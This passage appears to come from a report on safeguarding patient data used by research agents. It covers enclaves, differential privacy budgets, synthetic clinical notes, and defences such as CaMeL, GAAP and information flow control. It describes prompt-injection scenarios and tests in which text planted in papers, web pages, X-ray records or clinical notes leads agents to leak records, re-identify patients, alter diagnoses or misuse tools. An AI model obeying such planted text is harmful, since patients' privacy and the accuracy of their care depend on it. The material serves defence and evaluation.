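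Nixon, Kovalchuk and colleagues at University College London, with a co-author from UK LLC, have tested the kind of model that an enclave could run on its own computers. They describe their benchmark in an article for DARE UK, which funds work on secure research data. The benchmark is based on a survey that followed people from age 14 to 32. Experienced researchers had already written thousands of lines of code to turn the raw answers into 102 variables, so the team could compare the models' work with the researchers' work.

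The models were small enough to run on consumer hardware, and the best completed up to 87.9% of the tasks. If that rate applied evenly to all 102 variables, about 12 would be wrong. Some models, especially smaller ones, wrote code that ran normally but gave incorrect results. Output checkers might not notice such errors, because they look for disclosure and don't redo the analysis.

The experiment tested whether the models could do the work but not whether planted text could mislead them. A local model avoids sending records to an outside company, but it may be easier to mislead than the strongest commercial models. In the privacy tests by Chen and colleagues, for example, the open model GPT-OSS-120B was much less resistant to indirect attacks than GPT-5.4.

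Rules on AI may become more consistent across UK enclaves. HDR UK, the national institute for health data science, plans to develop shared guidelines in 2026–27 and pilot them in a few enclaves.

In the EU, the European Health Data Space regulation, adopted in 2025, will make enclaves the standard way to reuse health data for research. Researchers will apply to a national body for a permit and work in an enclave, which the regulation calls a secure processing environment. Only people named in the permit may enter, the environment must log what they do, and they may download only non-personal data. The regulation also forbids attempts to re-identify patients. Most of these rules are due to apply from March 2029.

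The regulation allows researchers to train and test AI systems on health data. Because they can download only non-personal data, a model that has memorised patients' details would presumably have to stay inside the enclave. An agent could not hold a permit, so a named researcher would probably be responsible for what it did. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that such legal rules also need practical oversight of how people use the data once they have access.

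### Datasets that researchers download

Many researchers don't use an enclave. MIMIC, a collection of de-identified hospital records that some research agents already query, is available through PhysioNet, a repository run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers have to verify their identity, complete a course on research ethics and sign an agreement before they can download the files to their own computers. They promise to keep the data secure, not to share it and not to try to identify anyone, but no one reviews what they export.

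In guidance first published in 2023, PhysioNet treats sending MIMIC data to a service such as ChatGPT, or to a company's model through its API, as sharing the data with a third party, which breaks the agreement. PhysioNet suggested certain cloud services instead, including one where researchers could opt out of having the provider's staff review their data. The rule resembles NIH's for controlled-access genomic data, and compliance depends on each researcher.

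UK Biobank's experience shows how hard it is to recover data after a download. Before 2024, about 1,500 institutions could download its data under agreements that required them to delete their copies when the project ended. UK Biobank says about 700 institutions have not confirmed that they did so.

Researchers also expose downloaded data by accident. Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers have uploaded participants' records along with it. The Next Web, citing an investigation by the Guardian, reports that UK Biobank sent the code-sharing site GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025 asking it to remove data. One dataset contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants. A coding agent that publishes a project folder could easily make the same mistake.

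### The cancer group's agent in an enclave

If the cancer group runs its agent inside the enclave with a local model, most of the ways the agent could previously send data out are closed.

| Way out | What happens in the enclave |
| --- | --- |
| Web requests | Closed, because there is no internet access |
| Messages | Closed, except to other members of the project |
| Shared files | Closed to outsiders, but everyone on the project can open them |
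| Calls to outside models | Closed, unless the enclave approves a connection |
| The finished report | Open, after output checking |

An injected instruction could no longer make the agent send the table to a stranger's website, and the agent couldn't search for the newspaper article about the man with the rare tumour. Both protections hold even if the agent follows every injected instruction it reads.

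The group still has to import published papers for its comparison. An instruction planted in a paper could make the agent use another imported document to identify a patient, or put unnecessary details into a table that the group plans to publish. Enclaves can limit this risk by restricting imports. OpenSAFELY bans researchers from importing data files, and UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* describes new controls to prevent uploads from untrusted sources. Clinical notes already inside the enclave could also contain planted text.

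Connecting an enclave to an outside model would undo much of its protection, because patient details would leave the enclave before any checker could see them. The strongest open models can run locally, but DARE UK notes that they often need computers that most researchers don't have.

The group could instead divide the work between two agents. One would stay in the enclave and calculate survival from the patients' rows. Once staff had checked and released the results, a second agent outside the enclave would use web search to compare them with the literature. An injected instruction on a web page could then reach only the second agent, which would have no patient records to leak.

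This arrangement is slower. In the original example, the agent noticed that one study counted survival from diagnosis and immediately recalculated the cohort's figures. With two agents, the group would have to request another export, which could take ten more days. The new table could also create a differencing problem. If one patient had no recorded date of diagnosis, the first table would cover 1,200 patients and the second 1,199. If both tables gave the number of deaths, anyone who had them could subtract one number from the other to find out whether that patient had died.

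Agents could also produce far more outputs than people can check. Suppose that an agent makes 200 tables overnight and the group asks to export all of them. If each of two checkers spends five minutes on every table, the work takes

200 × 5 × 2 = 2,000 minutes,

or about 33 hours, before anyone compares the 19,900 pairs. UK Biobank estimated that checking its human researchers' outputs manually would take more than 80 full-time staff. Human checkers therefore can't keep up with agents that request everything they produce.

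They may not have to, because most of an agent's tables are intermediate steps that nobody needs outside the enclave. If the group requested only the five tables for its paper, the same two checkers would need 50 minutes in total. An enclave could enforce this by limiting the number of outputs each project may request, which would also leave fewer pairs to compare.

Automated checks can handle more files, but some also depend on who the researcher is. UK Biobank plans to rate each file red, amber or green, and to use a score for the researcher's credibility to help decide how staff review the amber ones. An agent working through a trusted researcher's account would benefit from the researcher's good score, even if an injected instruction had misled it. Enclaves that use such scores should record which files an agent produced and review those files without giving them credit for the researcher's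 score.

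## Differential privacy for queries made by agents

With differential privacy, the agent sends questions, such as how many patients had a side effect, to a query system that adds random noise to each answer. The agent never sees individual patient records. The noise limits what anyone can learn about one patient from all the answers together, whatever else they already know, so nobody has to compare each table of results with all the others to check for leaks.

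### The definition

Near and Darais (2023), in a draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* for NIST, describe the promise in plain terms: the result of an analysis will be about the same whether or not you contribute your data. Formally, a procedure M is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible answers.

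Here M is the query system, including its noise. D and D′ are two versions of the data that are identical except that one includes a particular patient and the other doesn't. Either version can be D, so the limit applies in both directions. S can be any set of answers, such as "44 or more". The probabilities come only from the noise, because the patients' data are fixed.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much her data can change the probability of any answer. If ε were 0, no patient's data could affect these probabilities, so the answers would be useless. If ε is 0.5, her data can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Suppose someone attempting membership inference starts out 10% sure that she is in the data. The odds of 1 to 9 can rise by at most that factor, so the person ends up at most about 15% sure.

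Many systems use a looser version that adds a small number, δ (delta), to the right-hand side. δ should be much smaller than 1 divided by the number of records. With 1,000 records and a δ of 1/1,000, a system could publish one randomly chosen patient's entire record and still satisfy the definition.

Differential privacy limits only what people learn because a patient took part in a study. If the study shows that a drug often damages the kidneys, anyone who knows she takes it learns something about her risk, but they would have learned it without her data too.

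### Adding noise to a count

The amount of noise depends on the question's sensitivity, the most that adding or removing one patient could change the true answer. A count changes by at most 1, so its sensitivity is 1. The Laplace mechanism, a standard method, adds noise from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The distribution's width, called the scale, is the sensitivity divided by ε.

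Suppose that 42 patients in the cancer group's table had a side effect, and the system answers at ε = 0.5. The noise has a scale of 1/0.5 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8, so about 95% of answers would fall between 36 and 48. If one of those patients had not been in the table, the true count would be 41, and the probability curve for the answers would shift left by one. This shift changes the curve's height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/2), the maximum the definition allows.

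The same noise protects against differencing. In the earlier tables, cancer had returned in 11 patients of all ages and in 10 patients under 85. If the system added this noise to both counts, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 4, so a reader could not tell whether the true difference was 0 or 1.

For totals and averages, the system also caps each patient's value, for example at 30 days, so that one patient's year-long stay can't change the result too much. At ε = 0.5, the noise in the total then has a scale of 60 days. In an average over 1,200 patients, the scale is 0.05 days, which hardly matters, but over 25 patients it is 2.4 days.

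### Why repeated questions need a budget

Each answer uses up some privacy. Under basic composition, the total ε of several answers is the sum of their individual values.

Suppose that an agent asks for the count of 42 a hundred times, and the system adds fresh noise each time. The errors tend to cancel out, so the standard deviation of the average is

2.8/√100 ≈ 0.28.

If the agent rounds this average to the nearest whole number, it will get 42 about 92% of the time. The total ε has reached 100 × 0.5 = 50. Since e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹, the guarantee now provides almost no protection, even though every answer was properly noisy.

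Better formulas for the total reduce it too little to help the hospital here. In *From One Query to Many*, a survey of private systems for language models, Zhang (2026) calculates that 100 answers at ε = 1 each add up to about 83.5 under the best general formula, instead of 100. At ε = 3 or more per answer, the reduction is negligible.

A system can protect against repeated queries by storing its first answer and returning it every time. But the agent could get around this by asking about men and women separately and adding the results, or by splitting the patients by year of treatment. The system therefore needs a privacy budget, a limit on total ε after which it stops answering.

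A budget of 5 would allow ten questions at ε = 0.5. If each patient belongs to only one cell of a table, as in a count of side effects by age group, the whole table uses no more of the budget than a single count. But an agent that made 200 overlapping tables overnight would have only 0.025 for each. The noise in every count would then have a standard deviation of about 57, which is larger than the 42 the group wanted to measure.

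### Who keeps the budget

The query system should keep one running total of the privacy budget used for each group of patients, across all sessions, accounts and projects. If every session started with a new budget of 5, ten sessions would allow a total of 50, and so would ten colleagues with separate accounts. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes tracking the budget across even one long session as an open problem.

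LinkedIn runs one of the few documented systems that answer questions interactively. It lets marketers ask about the people who engage with their content, according to Ted's post *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* on a privacy researcher's blog. Each answer uses ε = 0.15 of the privacy budget, and a repeated question gets the same answer all day. A monthly cap limits each analyst to a total ε of 34.9. Two analysts who pooled their answers could reach 69.8, so a hospital with several agents would need a shared cap.

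The agent shouldn't track its own privacy budget, because an injected instruction could make it treat the budget as reset. In *PIMENTO*, Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Luna a privacy policy and asked it to comply, and 18% to 52% of its answers revealed prohibited information, depending on the benchmark. When a database enforced the policy instead, the rate was 0% to 2.1%, and every leak came from a mistake in translating the policy into database rules. The experiment tested rules about who may see what, so it doesn't measure how well a model would track a budget, but a model could fail to follow a budget too.

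### When an injected instruction changes the questions

If the query system enforces the budget, the guarantee holds no matter who chooses the questions. Composition allows each question to depend on earlier answers, so the guarantee covers an attacker who plans the questions carefully. A sentence planted in a paper could make the agent ask about the man with the rare tumour, but the agent would get only noisy answers that count towards the same budget, and it would have no patient's record to send to anyone.

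The attacker could still waste the budget on useless questions and leave the group unable to finish its study. The group could reduce this risk by reserving most of the budget for questions it planned in advance.

The guarantee fails if the agent can also open the raw rows. Near and Darais warn that a leak of raw data "will completely nullify" it. If a patient isn't in the data, the probability that the system prints her record is 0, and e^ε × 0 is still 0, however large ε is. So if she is in the data, the definition allows a private system to print her record with probability at most δ. Zhang uses this argument to show that a system loses its guarantee if it displays the documents behind an answer. A research group would lose the protection in the same way if it gave its agent a private query tool along with a copy of the table or logs that contain rows.

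### Small groups, families and long records

Differential privacy adds the same amount of noise to a count however many patients the count covers. At ε = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.2% of a count of 1,200, 7% of a count of 42 and 94% of a count of 3. For a rare disease, an answer of 3 could easily come from a true count of 0 or 6. An agent might report that nobody had a complication when three people did. Making the count of 3 accurate would require a much larger ε, which would weaken protection for the patients who are easiest to identify.

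Genomic data are difficult for a different reason, which is that each person affects every frequency. For ten variant frequencies from 1,200 patients, each patient contributes up to two copies of each variant, or 20 in total, so at ε = 0.5 the noise in each count has a scale of 40 out of 2,400 copies. That may be tolerable for a common variant. For half a million variants from 200 patients, the sensitivity is a million and the scale is two million, although each true count is at most 400. Other kinds of noise give more accurate results, but not nearly accurate enough to make such a file useful.

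The definition limits what the answers reveal about one person at a time, but relatives share DNA and often illnesses. For a group of m people, the combined limit is m × ε. If ε is 0.5, a family of four has a combined limit of 2.

The same multiplication applies when a system protects documents instead of people. Zhang gives the example of a patient with 20 records in a system that guarantees ε = 10 per document. The general limit for that patient is ε = 200, which is no protection in practice. A hospital can avoid this by defining D and D′ as differing by all of one patient's records and capping how many entries each patient contributes to an answer. However, the cap discards the most data from people with long records, who are often the sickest.

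### Private answers from free text

Adding noise to a number is straightforward, but there is no obvious way to do the same to a clinical note. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) points out that adding noise to text may replace one medication with a similar one. Protecting single words also does little for the patient, because a reader can often work out the private detail from the rest of the text.

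PIMENTO avoids the problem by turning notes into a database and adding noise only to counts. A language model translates the user's question into a database query, and the amount of noise needed depends on the query. For example, a system could use either of two sets of tables to count the patients who received a drug from cardiologists. Both give the same answer, but in one set a single row might connect to hundreds of prescriptions, which requires far more noise. PIMENTO searches for a correct query that needs the least noise. It found one for 71% to 75% of 886 test questions, depending on the model, at ε = 1 per question plus a one-time ε of 1.6. About a fifth of its queries were wrong even before noise was added. Its privacy definition protects one database row at a time, so a hospital would have to check what that means for patients with many rows.

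Other systems let a model search the documents and write an answer. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each document its own privacy budget. A question draws only on the budgets of the documents that match it, and the system stops using a document once its budget runs out. This allowed hundreds of questions within a total ε of about 10, whereas drawing on every document's budget for every question might have required about 1,000. One test used some 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instead selects a few keywords privately and has the model answer from those, but its ε covers only one answer, so the total grows with each question.

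Zhang, who also co-wrote *Private-RAG*, points out that if each document's budget allows only one use, a document that matches 1% of questions has a half-life of about 70 questions, and one that matches 25% has a half-life of fewer than three. A research agent asks many related questions about the same patients, so it would quickly lose access to the records it needed most.

### Synthetic notes

A hospital could avoid counting the agent's questions by using its privacy budget once, to train a language model on real notes with noise added during training. The model then writes synthetic notes for the agent to query. The agent can ask as many questions as it likes, because analyzing the output of a differentially private process doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee as long as nobody goes back to the real notes.

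Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, tested whether such notes still contain protected information. The researchers, from the University of Manitoba, Laval University and McGill University, trained three models on 1,304 real clinical notes whose identifiers had already been replaced with realistic false ones. They prompted each model with key phrases from one of these notes, leaving out any identifiers, and checked whether that note's identifiers reappeared. The table shows how many of the 1,304 notes had identifiers reappear, averaged over three runs with the shorter prompts.

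| ε | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-2 Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27 | 13 | 15 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 30 | 19 | 28 |
| No differential privacy | 29 | 25 | 49 |

Differential privacy reduced leakage from GPT-2 considerably but made almost no difference for Llama-3.1. Some of GPT-2's reduction may only reflect worse notes, since the share of prompted topics it covered fell from 24% to about 5%.

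These leaks are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that adding or removing one note hardly changes the probability of any output. Outputs can still contain names. If a hospital's name appears in hundreds of notes, or the model learned it before this training began, removing one note has little effect on the probability that the model writes it. In one case, the real note said that a patient worked at "Alaska Air", the prompt mentioned "Alaska", and the model wrote "Alaska Airlines". Sarkar and colleagues think that most of the leakage came from words the models already knew.

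The prompts probably contributed too, because they came from the real notes, and the noise in training doesn't protect information that the researchers put into a prompt afterwards. When the researchers left identifiers in the key phrases, the number of affected notes for Llama-3.1 at ε = 1 rose from 27 to 293. They also set δ to 1/1,304, which is large enough to permit the release of one entire note at random.

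Noise is better at hiding unusual text that a model could have learned only from the training data. Sarkar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted five invented private details in Yelp reviews, each repeated 100 times. An ordinary model reproduced four of them, while a model trained at ε = 4 reproduced none. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) reports that, without noise, three of five identifiers planted in clinical notes reappeared. Hospitals should therefore remove identifiers before training and check the synthetic notes afterwards, even if they also use differential privacy.

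Synthetic notes can also lose the information that researchers need. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) used them to train models that assign diagnosis codes. The models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, levelled off at about 0.22, partly because the synthetic notes had lost rare diagnostic patterns. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) found that differentially private training on synthetic medical records reduced leakage but also substantially reduced capability. Instructing a model to rewrite the records and replace private details gave a better balance, but rewriting provides no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

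### The dispute over ε and accuracy

Ted's list includes several releases of health data. Their ε values aren't directly comparable because they cover different things.

| Release | ε | What this ε covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's data on searches for symptoms | 1.68 | One user for one day |
| Google's data on searches about COVID-19 vaccination | 2.19 | One user for one day |
| Apple's data on the types of health data people use | 2 | One user for one day |
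| Israel's data on births in 2014 | 9.98 | One birth, for the entire release |

Under basic composition, someone who searched for symptoms every day for a month could have a total ε of 30 × 1.68, or about 50. Israel's ε is higher than 1.68, but it is a limit for the whole release. Hod and Canetti developed that release with the country's Ministry of Health and describe it in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024). They believe it was the first of its kind. None of the deployments on Ted's list with a published ε involves genomic data.

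Ted argues in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* that privacy budgets (ε) above 5 don't look great. At ε = 7, someone who is 10% sure of a fact about a patient could become more than 99% sure. Zhang notes that ε = 10 allows a probability to change by a factor of about 22,000, and found that the papers using that value gave no justification for it based on real deployments. They seem to use it because their systems start to become useful at that level.

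The argument for larger values of ε is that ε limits the best possible attack, and known attacks are much less successful. In the studies Zhang reviewed, membership inference had AUC scores of 45 to 53 against systems at ε = 10 and 61 to 66 against systems without protection, where guessing gets 50. The guarantee alone would have allowed a score above 99.9. These results are encouraging, but a later attack could do better, and the tests compared documents from different sources, which makes the scores harder to interpret. An attacker who chooses an agent's questions through an injected instruction also has some of the control that the worst case assumes. A large ε is therefore easier to justify for one fixed release than for a system that answers an agent's questions.

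People also disagree about whether the lost accuracy is acceptable in medicine. *Practicing Differential Privacy in Health Care* (2013) describes opinions ranging from the view that differential privacy "can never be used in real life" to the view that it is the only viable approach. *SAFENLIDB* (2025) reports that training a model to protect a database gave more accurate answers than adding noise did. But that protection depends on the model's behaviour, which an injected instruction is meant to change.

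Better disclosure would make it easier to judge which values of ε work. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that ε varies more in industry than in academic research, and that companies often don't disclose enough about their choices. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) announced a public record of deployments, which NIST has proposed hosting.

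For the cancer group, the choice depends mostly on the question. A survival comparison across 1,200 patients can probably tolerate the noise added at a small ε, so the group could let an agent run it through a private query system. A study of three patients with a rare tumour can't tolerate that noise, so it would be better for researchers to do it in an enclave, with people checking the results.

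## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Privacy budgets and enclaves protect patients even when an injected instruction has misled the agent, because neither relies on the model's judgement. A research group can apply the same principle to an agent that works with raw records by assuming that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions, and limiting which records the agent can open and where it can send them.

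### Controls inside and outside the model

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) sort defences against injected instructions by where they act. Developers can train the model to resist these instructions, can filter or mark text before the model reads it, or can restrict the system around the model. Training, filtering and marking depend on how the model responds to text, so they make attacks less likely to succeed but can't rule them out. System restrictions apply regardless of the model's output.

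| Control | What it does | Does it still work if the model obeys planted text? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Tell the model to ignore commands in documents | No |
| Markers on untrusted text | Show the model which text came from outside | No |
| Detectors | Remove or flag text that looks like an attack | No, if the detector missed the text |
| Permissions | Limit which records and tools the agent can use, for example with a fixed check before each access | Yes |
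| Isolation | Keeps the agent away from other files and computers | Yes |
| Egress control | Blocks destinations that nobody has approved | Yes |
| Information flow control | Blocks a transfer because of where the data came from | Yes |

David C advises designers to rely more on safeguards that contain no language model, and is wary of detectors that look for known attack phrases because an attacker can endlessly reword an instruction. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) found in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that defences that leave privacy decisions to the model leaked far more under three new attacks than under the attacks they were designed to withstand.

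The same reasoning applies when nobody is attacking. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026), which is about hiding part of a research program's code from a coding agent, argues that the barrier can't depend on the agent's cooperation, because the agent might misread its task or make a faulty tool call. Once the agent reads a file, the contents enter its conversation and go to whoever runs the model, so a rule has to stop the agent from reading the file.

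### Four layers at a healthcare company

Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes how a healthcare technology company secured nine agents that it uses in its daily work. The agents can run commands, query databases and send messages. The design has four layers:

- Isolation: each agent runs in a sandbox, which intercepts its requests to the operating system and keeps it away from other agents' files.
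- Protected credentials: a separate program holds the passwords and access keys and adds them to the agent's requests, so the agent never sees them.
- Egress control: the network lets each agent contact only the destinations on its own list, and blocks and logs everything else.
- Prompt integrity: software records who sent each message and marks outside text as untrusted, and written rules tell the model not to obey that text.

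The isolation costs little. It adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

In March 2026, another agent audited all nine agents and reported four high-severity findings. One agent's start-up file contained 12 access keys, another contained a key to a cloud service, and two agents had files of credentials that any user of the same machine could read. The company fixed all four that day. Six of the nine had no significant problems.

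All four findings were careless storage of credentials rather than attacks, so they show that a routine audit is worthwhile, but not that the four layers would stop an injected instruction. Maiti concludes that the design directly addresses nine of the eleven cases in *Agents of Chaos*, but reasoned from the design without repeating the attacks or comparing the agents with an unprotected group.

The paper describes a 90-day deployment, but its dated steps span about five weeks, from 3 February to 11 March. The complete four-layer version was still a "migration target" at the end. By then the company was logging outgoing connections and filtering website names, but didn't yet have a separate list of destinations for each agent. Maiti is an executive at Commure and the founder and chief executive of nFactor Technologies, and so may have a commercial interest in the design's success. The paper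 is therefore more useful as a description of a sensible design than as evidence of how well it works.

Maiti calls prompt integrity "the most brittle" layer because it relies on the model to follow instructions about how to treat its inputs. If that layer fails, the other three should still limit the damage. The auditing agent is another weak point because it can log in to every machine, and Maiti suggests that companies explore scanners that aren't agents.

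### What egress control misses

Egress control restricts where an agent can send data, but usually not what data it sends. If a site is on the list of approved destinations, the agent can send it either a literature search or a patient's record.

The list can also allow contact with more people than it seems to. Maiti's design lets some agents contact Slack and Telegram, messaging services with many users outside the company. Docker's *Policies*, a guide to sandboxes for agents, warns that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's also allows access to anything users have posted there. A list with three entries could therefore let an agent reach millions of possible recipients, as well as pages that anyone can write.

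Shorter lists of allowed sites are safer but need more upkeep, because sites change their network addresses and researchers need new sources. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A group that knows which papers it needs could avoid much of this work by downloading them beforehand and giving the agent no internet access.

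### How information flow control works

Information flow control follows the data as well as checking the destination. In the cancer group's case, it would work in three steps:

1. When the agent's software reads something, it attaches a label that records the source. Every value from the table of 1,200 patients gets the label "patient data", and text from a paper gets the label "outside text".
2. Anything made from a labelled value inherits the label. If the agent combines a patient's age and diagnosis into a search phrase, the phrase is also "patient data".
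3. Before a tool runs, a program outside the model compares the labels with a set of rules. If the rules let patient data go to the group's own folder but not to a search engine, the program saves the file and refuses the search.

A planted sentence can't sway the third step, because the program reads only the labels.

Labels also have to cover actions that depend on patient data, even if the actions include none of it. Suppose an agent emails a colleague "analysis finished" only if a particular patient has died. The email contains nothing from the table, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the death when the email arrives.

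Labels spread quickly as a result. The median survival of all 1,200 patients is also labeled "patient data", although the group wants to publish it. Someone must be able to remove the label, and in an enclave the output checkers effectively do this when they approve a result.

Labels are hard to track in an ordinary agent because the model reads everything in one conversation, so anything it writes could depend on anything it has read. After the agent opens one patient's row, cautious software would have to label all its later searches as patient data and block them. Some newer systems avoid this by having the model write a program, in which software can trace each value separately.

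### CaMeL and its cost

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A second, quarantined model processes the untrusted text but can't use any tools. The planning model never receives that text, so an instruction hidden in it can't add a step to the program.

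Willison had proposed a similar pair of models in 2023, but CaMeL's developers found a gap in his design. If a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, the quarantined model may have to find Bob's address in an email, and planted text could make it return a stranger's address. The program would then follow the correct steps but send the document to the wrong person. Because the address came from an email, CaMeL labels it as untrusted and asks the user before sending anything to an unknown recipient.

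The division could also help hospitals that don't want to send records to an outside company. Willison points out that the planning model has to be highly capable, while the quarantined model can be smaller and run locally. A hospital could use a commercial model to write the program and keep the patient data on its own computers.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents, using five models and 949 attacks on each. They turned off the rules about labels, so the results show only the effect of separating the plan from the data. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. In the attacks that still succeeded, one agent had passed untrusted text to another as part of a request, and the second agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. When the agents had to send instructions and data separately, no attacks succeeded.

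The averages combine models with very different rates. CaMeL reduced the rate for GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%, but GPT-5.5 had a rate of 0% even without it. The benchmark's attacks were apparently too weak to show how much CaMeL would help a newer model.

CaMeL's main disadvantage is that agents using it complete fewer tasks. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a larger loss. In its tests, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their setup, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

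The loss occurs because the planning model has to write the program before anyone has opened the data, so the agent can't revise its plan when it finds something unexpected.

### Letting the agent revise its plan

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system meant to restore some of that flexibility. GAAP also has the model write a program and tracks labels through it. But the program can return chosen results to the model, which then writes another program. Everything in the new program inherits the labels of the results the model saw.

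GAAP keeps a list of who may receive which data. If a transfer isn't on the list, the software asks the user and saves the answer. The company that runs the model counts as an outside party, so a hospital could allow the model to receive median survival but not individual rows.

GAAP also logs what it sends to each service. If an agent gives an airline a passport number and later downloads a booking confirmation, GAAP labels the confirmation as possibly containing the number. In a hospital, this would help when an agent saves patient details to a shared file and reopens it weeks later.

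Stanley and colleagues ran seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, and GAAP blocked every disclosure. With an unprotected agent, all seven attacks succeeded on at least some tasks. Five attacks still succeeded on some tasks when a second model judged each tool call, and five succeeded when a model wrote the rules in advance.

Agents using GAAP completed almost as many tasks as unprotected ones on AgentDojo, a common benchmark. They did 10% worse on AgentDyn, where tasks more often require an unexpected change of plan. With GAAP, the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28, and running both benchmarks cost $80.78 instead of $28.25. The benchmarks don't specify who may receive which data, so the researchers assumed the user approved every transfer. More tasks might fail at a hospital that refused some transfers.

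Labels also can't show whether a sentence identifies a patient, because "Survival was similar in both groups" and "the 41-year-old died in March" could both come from the same table. Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, uses a separate model to compare each outgoing text with the protected records. That model isn't given the agent's conversation, and the agent can't skip the check. Across their tests, 0% to 3.3% of protected items leaked, and agents completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. The tests involved people trying to talk an agent into sharing private data and didn't include injected instructions, so the rates may not apply to such instructions.

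### A test on medical reports

Unlike these experiments, the one in *Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) used a medical system. It tested a similar approach on an application that writes medical reports, including reports on whether patients have Covid-19. In the original version, one agent had all the tools and data. The redesign followed TRiSM, the consultancy Gartner's framework for managing AI risks. It divided the work between several agents, gave each one only the data and tools for its part, and blocked any tool that wasn't on the agent's list. It also screened requests with a detector.

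Kearns planted text in clinical notes and in the records of similar X-rays that the agents looked up. The patients were invented. The table combines the results for five small commercial models.

| Goal of the attack | Attempts on each version | Successes, original | Successes, redesigned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the diagnosis, using a clinical note | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| Change the diagnosis, using an X-ray record | 50 | 24 | 10 |
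| Reveal patient records or hidden instructions | 70 | 9 | 3 |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace the report | 25 | 10 | 0 |

Seven attacks revealed patient records in the original version and none did in the redesigned one. The three remaining disclosures contained the system's own instructions or technical details.

Kearns changed everything at once and started from an insecure application, so the study doesn't show how much each control contributed. The detector accounted for at most 6 of the 43 attacks that the redesign newly stopped. The list of allowed tools accounted for another 6, and in those cases the logs show the model attempting a forbidden call and the software blocking it. This is direct evidence that an external control can work after planted text has misled the model.

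The exact rates are less reliable. Kearns ran each attack once per model, scored the results alone, and grouped the attacks by goal only after seeing the results. None of the attacks was adapted to the new defences. Kearns also works for a partner of the company whose software the application uses. Even so, the experiment supports the limited conclusion that taking away data and tools helps against attacks that need them, but does much less against an attack that only changes what the report says.

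### Separating the papers from the patients

The cancer group can apply these ideas by ensuring that no model reads both a stranger's text and the patients' rows. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A paper's author has no right to open the hospital's table, so a model reading the paper shouldn't be able to either.

The group could divide the comparison into four parts:

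1. A planning model sees the researchers' question and the names of the table's columns, and writes a program for the analysis.
2. A reading model receives the papers and web pages but no patient data, and has no tools. For each study, it fills in a form with the number of patients, the median survival in months, and whether survival was counted from diagnosis or treatment.
3. Ordinary statistical code calculates survival from the table, and no language model sees the rows.
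4. The program puts the two sets of figures into a report, which a person checks before anyone outside the group receives it.

The program also runs the literature searches, using words from the researchers' question. If the program put a value from the table into a search, the label would block the search.

Some studies count survival from diagnosis and others from treatment, so the planning model can include both calculations for the cohort and let the form determine which one runs. A planted sentence could then cause the wrong one to run, but neither sends any rows out. The group also avoids the delay of having one agent inside an enclave and another outside, because nobody has to approve an export between the two steps.

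Separation also makes accidental re-identification less likely. The reading model might find the newspaper article about the man with the rare tumour, but it has no table rows to match him to. The form has no space for his name or story, so neither can reach the part of the program that handles the table. If the group added a "comments" box to the form and let another model read the comments alongside the rows, the risks of injection and re-identification would both return.

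Clinical notes are harder to handle because they are private and may contain planted text. A model that reads them needs to work without web access or messaging and return only short answers in a fixed format, such as a tumour's stage.

The group does lose some flexibility. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper that presents this as a deliberate choice to give up an agent's ability to do arbitrary tasks in return for security. For example, if one study left out everyone who died within 30 days of treatment, the comparison would be unfair, but the program wouldn't detect the problem because the form has no field for it. A researcher who spotted it would have to change the form and rerun the analysis.

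### What can still go wrong

The search company is a permitted destination, and it receives whatever the program searches for. If a researcher types "find patients like our 41-year-old with this tumour" into the question, those details have no label because they didn't come from the table. GAAP has the same weakness, and Stanley and colleagues tell users to keep private data out of their requests.

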